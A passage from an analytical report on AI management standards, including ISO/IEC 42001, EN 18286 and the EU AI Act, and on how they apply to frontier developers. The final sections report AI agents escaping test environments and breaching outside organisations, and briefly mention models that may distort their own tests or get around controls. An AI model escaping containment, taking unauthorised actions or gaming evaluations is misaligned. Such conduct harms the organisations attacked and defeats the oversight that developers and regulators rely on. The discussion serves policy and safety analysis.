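Pollution is a harder test, because most of the people who suffer from it are neither customers nor employees. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash analysed more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than the others, even after allowing for their earlier emissions, their record of obeying the law and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. The title refers to the standard's limited power to monitor and punish. ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no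 level of performance, so this is evidence that a management standard can affect outcomes it does not specify.

ISO also promoted research on the benefits of ISO 14001 in a press release on the day it launched a new edition of the standard. FictionTalk reproduced the release in *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026). The research may be sound, but because ISO sells the standard, its announcement deserves less weight than an independent study.

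The results for quality management are more mixed. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared California companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with those that had not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Perhaps this should be expected, because ISO 9001 is about satisfying customers, who reward a company for good products but seldom know how many of its workers get hurt.

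Information security seems the closest comparison to AI, since it involves software and the same kind of audit, but its outcomes are harder to observe. Companies have reasons to hide breaches, and a company that improves its monitoring may discover more of them, so a good management system can make the figures look worse. The same would happen with AI if a certified company started to collect complaints properly.

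*No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of software security in small and medium-sized Danish companies, describes a debate about how much certificates reveal. It cites Guerra and Hinde, who argue that certificates of compliance are not enough for commercial devices in nuclear power plants. They also want evidence of how a device behaves and a search for its vulnerabilities. The argument applies to any system whose certificate covers paperwork more thoroughly than behaviour, including AI products that are less dangerous than a nuclear power plant.

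### Certificates without much behind them

An average effect can hide large differences between companies. Some reorganise their work around a standard, while others write the documents, pass the audit and carry on as before. Researchers call the second response symbolic adoption, or decoupling, because the certificate does not reflect how the company works.

In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann examined how well certified facilities put ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, into practice. The quality of implementation varied, and facilities that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it badly. They all had the same certificate, so a buyer could not have told them apart from certification alone.

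The problem does not disappear as a standard matures. ISMS-AC (2026) lists a December 2025 seminar on how to prevent information security management systems from becoming an empty formality. The Japanese scheme was more than twenty years old by then, and its users still thought the subject worth discussing.

ISO/IEC 42001 is similar to the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, which can lead companies to treat risk the same way under both. According to Savini, this is one of the most common problems at stage 1 of an audit. Companies assess dangers to information and other assets when they should start from the objectives of their AI. The recruitment agency, for example, might list the theft of applicants' data as a risk but forget that the software could reject the wrong people. Another common problem is an impact assessment process that does not meet the standard's requirements.

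DNV's auditors notice these things, which is reassuring, and a company that has to start again may learn from it. Savini also stresses that the standard is meant to protect the people affected by AI, not the organisation that uses it. A company that wants a certificate mainly to win contracts has no strong reason to care about this distinction, and will probably do only what its auditor insists on.

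### How far the older results apply to AI

The studies of safety and pollution standards show that auditing how an organization is managed can, at least on average, change more than its documents. This makes it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 could reduce some harms, but the safety and pollution standards had advantages that the AI standard lacks.

Injuries are fairly easy to recognise, and American employers have to record them under common definitions. Large factories also have to report their toxic emissions. Managers, researchers and regulators could therefore see whether the numbers improved after a company introduced ISO 45001 or ISO 14001. Many AI harms leave no such record. An applicant whom an agency's software unfairly rejects may never learn that software was involved, and the agency may count the rejection as a success.

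The financial incentive to prevent harm also differs. When workers are injured, their employer loses working days and pays higher insurance premiums, so a safety system can help the company as well as its workers. AI failures that annoy customers or shut down a service also hurt the company, and ISO/IEC 42001 is most likely to help with these. But unfair rejections by the agency's software may cost the agency nothing. Pollution is a partial exception, since it fell even though outsiders bore most of the harm. Polluters had another reason to act, however, because they faced regulators and published pollution figures.

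The small number of certified organisations is a further obstacle. Suppose that 5 per cent of uncertified companies have a serious AI incident in a given year, and that certification would reduce this to 4 per cent, the same proportional fall that Viswanathan and colleagues found for injuries. Researchers would need about 6,700 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Even if the rates were 20 and 16 per cent, they would need more than 1,400 in each group. There are some hundreds of certified organisations in the world, so a study of incidents could easily fail to detect an effect even if the standard worked as well as the one for safety.

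Researchers could learn more from routine outcomes, such as a recruitment agency's selection rates for men and women, than from counts of scandals. An agency makes thousands of decisions a month, so comparing its rates before and after certification would show a change much sooner. The comparison should include agencies that apply for a certificate later, because they are probably more like the early adopters than agencies that never apply. Certification bodies could ask every applicant to record the same few figures from the day it applies.

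## Using standards to show compliance with AI law

Companies have mostly sought ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to reassure customers, but a law can give them a stronger reason to follow a standard. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, a company that follows certain European standards is presumed to meet the duties those standards cover.

Most of these duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which is roughly the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use. The recruitment agency that wrote its own shortlisting software would be a provider if it worked in the EU.

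### From a request to a legal benefit

The EU has used standards in this way since 1985, when it began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave technical details to European standards bodies. For example, a law might require that a machine not burn people who touch it, and a standard would set a maximum surface temperature.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI standard to complete the whole process. The dates in the table come from Digital Policy Alert, the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), and Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post about the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

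| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards | May 2023, revised in June 2025 |
| Drafting | Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) | Project approved in October 2024 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC, after a formal vote | 12 July 2026 |
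| Assessment and citation | The Commission checks the text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, applicable from 14 October 2026 |

The European Commission can influence a standard at several of these steps. It described its role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explained the law to the committee and commented on drafts, but could not write the text or vote. CEN and CENELEC also had to report on their progress every six months.

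In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing draft AI standards. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC and planned to use for its final assessments. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible.

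Under one item on the checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this badly, because its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has clauses called "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission could hardly object, since the AI Act itself requires providers to manage their resources. But the mismatch shows that the EU designed this system for products and is now applying it to how companies run themselves.

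Citation gives a standard its legal effect. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es's *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Parliament and the member states can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption is worth

Suppose an inspector asks the recruitment agency how it controls changes to its software. Without a cited standard, the agency would have to argue from the general wording of the law that its procedure was good enough, and the inspector might disagree. If the agency shows that it follows the cited standard, EN 18286, its procedure is presumed to comply. The inspector can rebut that presumption, but has to explain why the procedure breaks the law anyway.

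A provider can also show compliance without following the standard. However, the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that following a harmonised standard can be the only practical way to show compliance. A large company might pay lawyers and engineers to defend its own method, but a small agency probably would not.

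A provider does not need a certificate to benefit from the presumption. As Smith explains, most providers of high-risk systems may check their own compliance. An independent "notified body" must assess some biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces. For hiring software, the presumption therefore usually rests on the provider's own assessment until an authority investigates.

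### What EN 18286 covers and leaves out

EN 18286 is meant to cover Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to its catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, the standard is primarily for organisations in any sector that put such systems on the market or into service.

Article 17 requires the provider's management system to include a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design, testing and data, a way to monitor systems after sale, and clear responsibilities for managers and staff. It must also include procedures for dealing with authorities, customers and suppliers.

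Other articles set the requirements for the AI system itself. The table shows the situation in October 2026, when JTC 21 was still working on the other standards.

| Article | Subject | A question for the recruitment agency | Cited standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Has it reduced the risks to applicants? | None |
| 10 | Data | Do its training data represent the people who apply? | None |
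| 12 | Logging | Does the software keep a record of its operation? | None |
| 13 | Transparency | Do employers know what the software does badly? | None |
| 14 | Human oversight | Can a recruiter overrule a rejection? | None |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Does the software work reliably, and can it resist an attack? | None |
| 17 | Quality management | Does the agency have procedures for all this and follow them? | EN 18286 |

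The last row overlaps with the others. EN 18286 covers how the agency collects, labels and stores data, because Article 17 mentions this, but following the standard does not create a presumption that the data meet the requirements of Article 10. An agency could therefore have an excellent procedure for checking its data and still break the law because the data it chose do not meet those requirements.

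EN 18286 is also of little help to employers who buy the software, because it is written for providers. Employers have their own duties under the AI Act, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, seven months after the Commission made its request. Using it for Article 17 of the AI Act would have saved a lot of work, but according to Smith, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act's final text. JTC 21's project for a separate standard was approved in October 2024.

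CEN and CENELEC have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard anyway. A European standard gives a presumption of conformity with a law only if the Commission cites it for that law, and the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in what the two documents mean by risk and in what their management systems are for.

ISO/IEC 42001 relates risk to the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the Act, hiring software that favours men therefore poses a risk to women's right not to suffer discrimination, even if the only objective of an agency using it is to fill vacancies quickly.

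The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this difference, but the agency may accept the harm it finds through the assessment. The AI Act requires a provider to reduce such risks, so the Commission's objection seems justified.

The two standards also differ in how much they leave to the company. A standard for the AI Act may not allow "arbitrary decision making by the provider", and Smith's example of this is a company selecting controls from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. The word "arbitrary" is a little unfair, because the company must give written reasons for its selection.

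In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, quality means meeting all the AI Act's requirements for providers. Smith notes that this surprises people used to other quality standards. The agency cannot meet the standard by pleasing its customers, the employers, if the software breaks the law in how it treats applicants.

This improves on ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not settle how large a difference between men's and women's selection rates is acceptable. EN 18286 is a management standard and is unlikely to set a minimum ratio between them. The agency would have to look to equality law and, eventually, to the standards on risk and data. The draft describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights, but only in an informative annex, so a provider could follow the standard without consulting any applicants.

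A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse many of its records for the draft standard, which has an annex showing which clauses of the two correspond. The company should not tell customers that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves compliance with the AI Act.

### Reporting a serious incident

The draft standard EN 18286 includes a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, which has no real equivalent among the main requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The duty has its own clause, which supports Article 73 of the AI Act. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to someone's health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

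Suppose the agency discovers that its software marks down applicants with career gaps of several months, and has therefore rejected many women who took maternity leave. If this breaks equality law, it is probably a serious incident. The agency would then have to report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The agency would also have to investigate and correct the problem.

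An agency that follows only ISO/IEC 42001 could fix the software without telling anyone about the incident. The standard has a control on telling users about incidents, but the agency might leave it out, and applying it would only inform employers, who are the software's users. The standard does not require the agency to report the incident to a regulator unless a law already does.

The duty to report incidents is only useful if the agency notices them, so the draft's clause on monitoring systems after they reach the market is at least as important as its clause on reporting. A provider that compares selection rates every month will find far more to report than one that waits for complaints. The provider is also the first to judge whether an incident is serious and whether its software caused it.

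### Late standards and postponed duties

The agency does not yet have to do any of this. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them without any cited standards.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

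| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The late standards were a major cause, but the regulation's recitals, which explain the reasons for it, also cite delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Together, these delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

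The delay was partly due to the Commission's timetable. The Commission made its first request more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so JTC 21 began work on a law whose text was still changing. It also gave the committee less than two years, whereas a European standard takes six years on average, by the Commission's own estimate. EN 18286 was quick by comparison, taking a little over three years from the request to adoption, and only 21 months from the approval of the project.

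When a law relies on standards, the people who write them can delay its effect without intending to, and some of them work for companies that would rather not face the law's duties. There is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose, but lawmakers have now shown that they will postpone duties when standards are late, which gives companies less reason to hurry next time.

As a fallback, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A credible threat to write specifications might have encouraged CEN and CENELEC to finish sooner, but the Commission would have needed the experts to write them.

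### The proposal to speed up standard-setting

On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, explains that the 2012 regulation has worked poorly for fast-moving technologies, particularly software, and has been hampered by uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software and welcomed the proposal.

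The proposed rules would set clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests and clarify when it may use common specifications instead. Companies could rely on interim documents while a full standard was being prepared, and the Commission could make more use of specifications from other organisations. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal.

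Four years would still have been too slow for the AI Act. A standard requested in May 2023 would have been ready in May 2027, nine months after the hiring rules were originally due to apply. Because AI changes so quickly, the interim documents could matter more than the shorter average time. The Commission could also wait until a standard exists before setting the date a duty takes effect, though this would give the standards bodies even more control over the timetable.

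Speed may also make it harder for outsiders to take part, because a charity with only one expert, unlike a large company, cannot send more people to more meetings. To counter this, the proposal includes stronger duties to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, though whether these duties work will probably depend on money.

### Who writes the rules

Who writes a standard matters more when the standard helps decide what counts as a breach of fundamental rights. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees JTC 21. It argued that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the public cannot find out who its members work for or read the minutes of its meetings.

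The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The opening letter noted that JTC 21 has to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. It also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. That statement seemed hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission has to monitor work on them in detail.

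The Commission accepted its duty to monitor the work and assess the result, but said the technical content was up to the standards bodies. It defended industry's role, saying that companies have the necessary expertise and are the main users of the standards. It also rejected the rules for expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude every company that sells AI.

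This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but a weak one against publishing affiliations, because publishing them would exclude nobody. The Commission objected that disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC. That objection is more convincing for draft standards, which the two bodies hope to sell, than for a list of names and employers.

On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. If this is right, the complaint about domination is at least exaggerated. But the results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access, and the only affiliation it shows for each expert is the national body that appointed them. The Commission has no official statistics. An "independent" could also be a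 consultant with clients in the industry, and the complainant wanted to know about such ties.

The number of experts a group has is an imperfect measure of its influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on quality management, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work. Together, these three and the European Trade Union Confederation receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU for standards on every subject, an amount a large AI company could easily spend on standards.

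Some critics would go further than the complainant. At a hearing in March 2026, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum said that the EU should not outsource such standards at all and that an accountable body should develop them, according to highlights published by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups. He also described the costs of taking part and the barriers for people with disabilities. An accountable public body would address the objection about legitimacy, but it would still need engineers who understand AI systems, many of whom work in the industry.

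In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission again, in a letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and tried to include different groups, but asked for a meeting about transparency, particularly whether the Commission had any legal means to demand more of it.

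In a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the case summary in its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the standards before approval was meaningful. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions.

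Two days later, the European Ombudsman published the notice *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cleared the Commission but supported the complainant's point about transparency and made suggestions, which the Commission is free to decline. Transparency requirements in the Commission's new proposal could make some of these suggestions binding. The inquiry covered only the Commission, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit.

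### Free access to harmonised standards

The Court of Justice settled part of this dispute on 5 March 2024. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and on sale. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people should be able to read the law for free.

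A rejected job applicant can therefore ask the Commission for EN 18286 now that it has been cited. The ruling does not give the applicant a right to ISO/IEC 42001, which has no such legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission's October proposal would make access easier by putting harmonised standards in dedicated repositories.

ISO and IEC earn money by selling standards, so the ruling may make them hesitate to let the EU use their texts as harmonised standards if anyone can then read them for free. Adach lists the effect of access on the use of international standards among the problems that led to the proposal. If the EU has to write more of its own standards as a result, companies that sell worldwide will have more documents to follow.

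The Court did not decide whether the public may also see minutes, lists of participants and other documents from the drafting stage. The Commission argues that the public may not, because a draft has no legal effect until the final text is cited. This is consistent with the ruling, but it means that people get free access to a standard only when it is too late to change it. Before that, they can comment through their national standards body during the public enquiry. This is not obvious to outsiders, and one reader of Smith's post asked whether the draft of EN 18286 was available anywhere to interested people outside the process.

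### Legal credit in American states

Some US states reward companies for following a recognised framework. The best-known framework is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. It is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

Texas's AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a company may escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, although the law does not name it. A certificate alone would not be enough, because the company also has to find the violation itself.

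Colorado's 2024 AI law went further. It named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for the risk management programmes of companies that use high-risk AI, and it offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while following a recognised framework. But legislators postponed the law before it took effect and continued to debate a replacement, so companies may not be able to rely on the 2024 text now.

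These provisions apply at a later stage than the EU's presumption. In Europe, the agency can point to EN 18286 before anyone accuses it of a violation. In Texas, it would use the framework as a defence after a violation, and might have to convince a court that it had "substantially" complied with a document full of recommendations. The advantages of the American approach are that it rewards companies for looking for their own mistakes and lets them use an existing framework, so the law does not have to wait for a new standard.

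## Applying formal standards to frontier AI developers

The recruitment agency knows roughly what its software can do before it assesses the risks, but a frontier developer often has to find out what its general-purpose model can do after training it. The model may be able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. EN 18286 is for providers of high-risk systems, and the AI Act has separate rules for companies that train general-purpose models.

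Five of a frontier developer's tasks matter especially to public safety: measuring the model's dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, protecting the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), containing the model during tests, and deciding whether to release it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

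### What the existing standards require for each task

| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 (guidance only) | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | An impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse; a control on defining tests | Advice on finding sources of risk and estimating consequences | Analysis of harms to the values at stake |
| Setting thresholds | Risk criteria of the developer's choice | Advice on choosing criteria | Acceptance levels of the developer's choice |
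| Securing weights | No specific control | Security as one possible objective | Nothing specific, unless security is among the chosen values |
| Containing models in tests | Controls on tests and suppliers, but no rule on isolation | Advice to consider whether controls might fail | Nothing specific |
| Deciding on release | A control under which the model must meet the developer's own requirements | Advice on comparing risks with the criteria | Executives' endorsement of the ranked values |

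ISO/IEC 42001 does not exclude any of these tasks. If a developer identifies theft of the weights as an unacceptable risk, it has to choose a treatment and get management's approval for any remaining risk, and an auditor can check that it did. But a developer could also conform while setting its thresholds so high that no model will reach them for years. The recruitment agency had the same freedom when it chose a minimum ratio of 0.65, but its choice affected only people who applied through it, whereas a frontier developer's thresholds affect even people who have never used its models.

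IEEE 7000 is harder to apply because a team has to describe the likely contexts of use and consult the people affected, and for a general-purpose model that means most kinds of work and nearly everyone. The value register would probably be the most useful part, because it would show who was responsible for the priorities behind a release.

The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is more relevant to the weights than any of the three. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says that the company's certificate covers the systems that support its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The certificate presumably covers the weights of the models behind those services. It is less clear whether it covers the weights of a stronger, unreleased model, which a thief might want more.

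### Where ordinary risk management fits badly

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the questions that frontier AI raises at each of the usual stages of risk management. It keeps the general structure of ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 but takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards. Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which is closer to the AI Act's definition than to the one in ISO/IEC 42001.

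ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 have been described as standards mainly for narrow AI, meaning systems with a limited range of tasks. An organisation applying ISO/IEC 42001 is expected to know its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer, but these roles blur when a customer trains a bought model further and sells the result. If the extra training weakens the model's safeguards, the standard does not specify which company should have tested for that.

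Thresholds are a larger difficulty. Older industries often state how much harm they will accept. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats the annual risk of death per plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

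Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds. A developer might decide that it needs stronger safeguards once a model can give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. Such a threshold describes what the model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use it, how many of them would try, and what else they would need. The same model is much less dangerous if only fifty vetted scientists can use it than if it is on a public website. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which may not show up in tests of a model's performance.

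Developers have a reason to use capability thresholds. They can measure a capability now, but any probability they gave for an AI-assisted biological attack would be close to a guess, because they have nothing like aviation's decades of crash records. The thresholds therefore seem acceptable as a temporary measure, provided the developer says which harm each one stands for and how the capability could lead to that harm.

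Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with some baseline. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones. But frontier developers use different baselines, including their own last model and their competitors' models, and these change as new models are released. A fixed baseline would prevent risk from compounding across releases. If each new model may instead be 10 per cent riskier than the one before it, the risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases, even though every release passed.

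The measurements are uncertain too. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers may test a model with fewer attempts, less computing time or worse tools than its users will have. For example, if a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts, there is an 82 per cent chance that ten test attempts will all fail. A user who makes 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An auditor who checks only that the test took place and that someone signed the result would find nothing wrong.

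Test results can also change with small differences in wording, and some models may behave in ways that make a test less accurate. Even with accurate results, a developer can't fully assess risk without knowing how well its safeguards work. Engineers in older industries know the limits of most safety devices from long experience, but many AI safeguards are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record of use.

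Ziosi and colleagues also criticise developers' safety policies for focusing more on what models can do and tend to do than on the tools and access they are given. This matters in testing because a model that is good at hacking can do little harm to outsiders if it can't connect to their systems.

### Which frontier developers hold certificates

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and OpenAI displays a badge for one. The table shows the scopes they describe on their websites.

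| Company | Scope | Certification body named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system, without a list of products or activities | Schellman |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business products and models, as AI producer and AI provider | None |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | None |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; in a separate announcement, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind, for the products in the separate announcement |

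Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, 13 months after ISO and IEC published the standard. The announcement mentions rigorous testing and monitoring but does not specify which activities the auditors examined. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't give the scope either. Anthropic also lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. The certificate may cover only those products, or Anthropic may list it there just because business customers are the ones who ask about certificates. Anthropic offers the certificate through its Trust Center, and a customer should read it before assuming either explanation.

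OpenAI describes the broadest scope of the four, and only its description mentions both models and the role of producer. The evidence that it holds a certificate is weaker, though. OpenAI's security page says that the company "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, whereas for information security it says that the company maintains certifications. Neither OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products each audit covers, nor its *Trust Portal* lists ISO/IEC 42001. The badge suggests that a certificate exists, but a customer should still ask who issued it.

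The other two companies name particular services. Google's page on the standard does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. It also states that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not mandate specific AI controls". Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers its workplace assistants, and the company announced the certification of a security product and of Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Such certification scopes are helpful to a business that wants to buy one of these services, but they give the public little information about how a developer tests a new model before selling it.

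### AI agents that left their test environments

Several AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked real organisations during tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three organisations' systems.

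According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models could reach the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic had deliberately switched off their safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the same day.

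None of this shows that ISO/IEC 42001 certification failed. Anthropic's public descriptions do not specify whether the scope of its certification includes tests of this kind. OpenAI's scope includes "models", but that could mean only the models it offers to customers. The UK institute ran its own test, so Anthropic's management system could have covered at most Anthropic's part in it.

Even if the tests were in scope, an incident would not automatically be a nonconformity. An auditor would ask whether the developer had identified escape as a risk, which controls it had chosen, and whether its staff had applied them. If its rules required someone to check that the environment was isolated, failing to do so would be a nonconformity. If the developer had no such rule because it had judged an escape very unlikely, the auditor would have to argue that the risk assessment was unsound, which is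 much harder. The standard also covers outside services, so the developer could not simply blame its supplier.

The incidents also show the limits of sampling. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident happened in a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one. A 95 per cent chance would have required reading about 89,000. Auditors can't read that many runs by hand, so they would have to check whether the developer monitors every run automatically and whether that monitoring works.

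Anthropic's review resembles the search for similar cases that clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires after a nonconformity. But clause 10 applies to an organisation's own failures, and this review followed a disclosure by a competitor, OpenAI. The standard would not have required OpenAI to make that disclosure.

### The rules that now apply to frontier developers

The most detailed set of rules is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed it.

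The Code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. A developer that signs it has to write a safety framework, assess risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and define measurable risk tiers. The developer also has to protect its model weights against named kinds of attacker and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The chapter therefore deals with most of the five tasks much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, although the developer still proposes its own risk tiers.

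Under the AI Act, developers may rely on the Code until there is a harmonised standard, but there seems to be no public draft of such a standard for frontier models.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission asked both companies in October about the summer's incidents and may open formal investigations in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The law and the companies' certificates focus on products, so a dangerous laboratory test may fall outside both.

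California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe their capability thresholds, how they protect unreleased weights and how they use outside assessors. It must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around its controls.

SB 53 also refers to standards, requiring a developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The law does not name a standard or require certification, so a developer could probably satisfy this with a short account of its ISO/IEC 42001 system. If a better standard appeared, developers would have to explain how they use it, even if the law had not changed.

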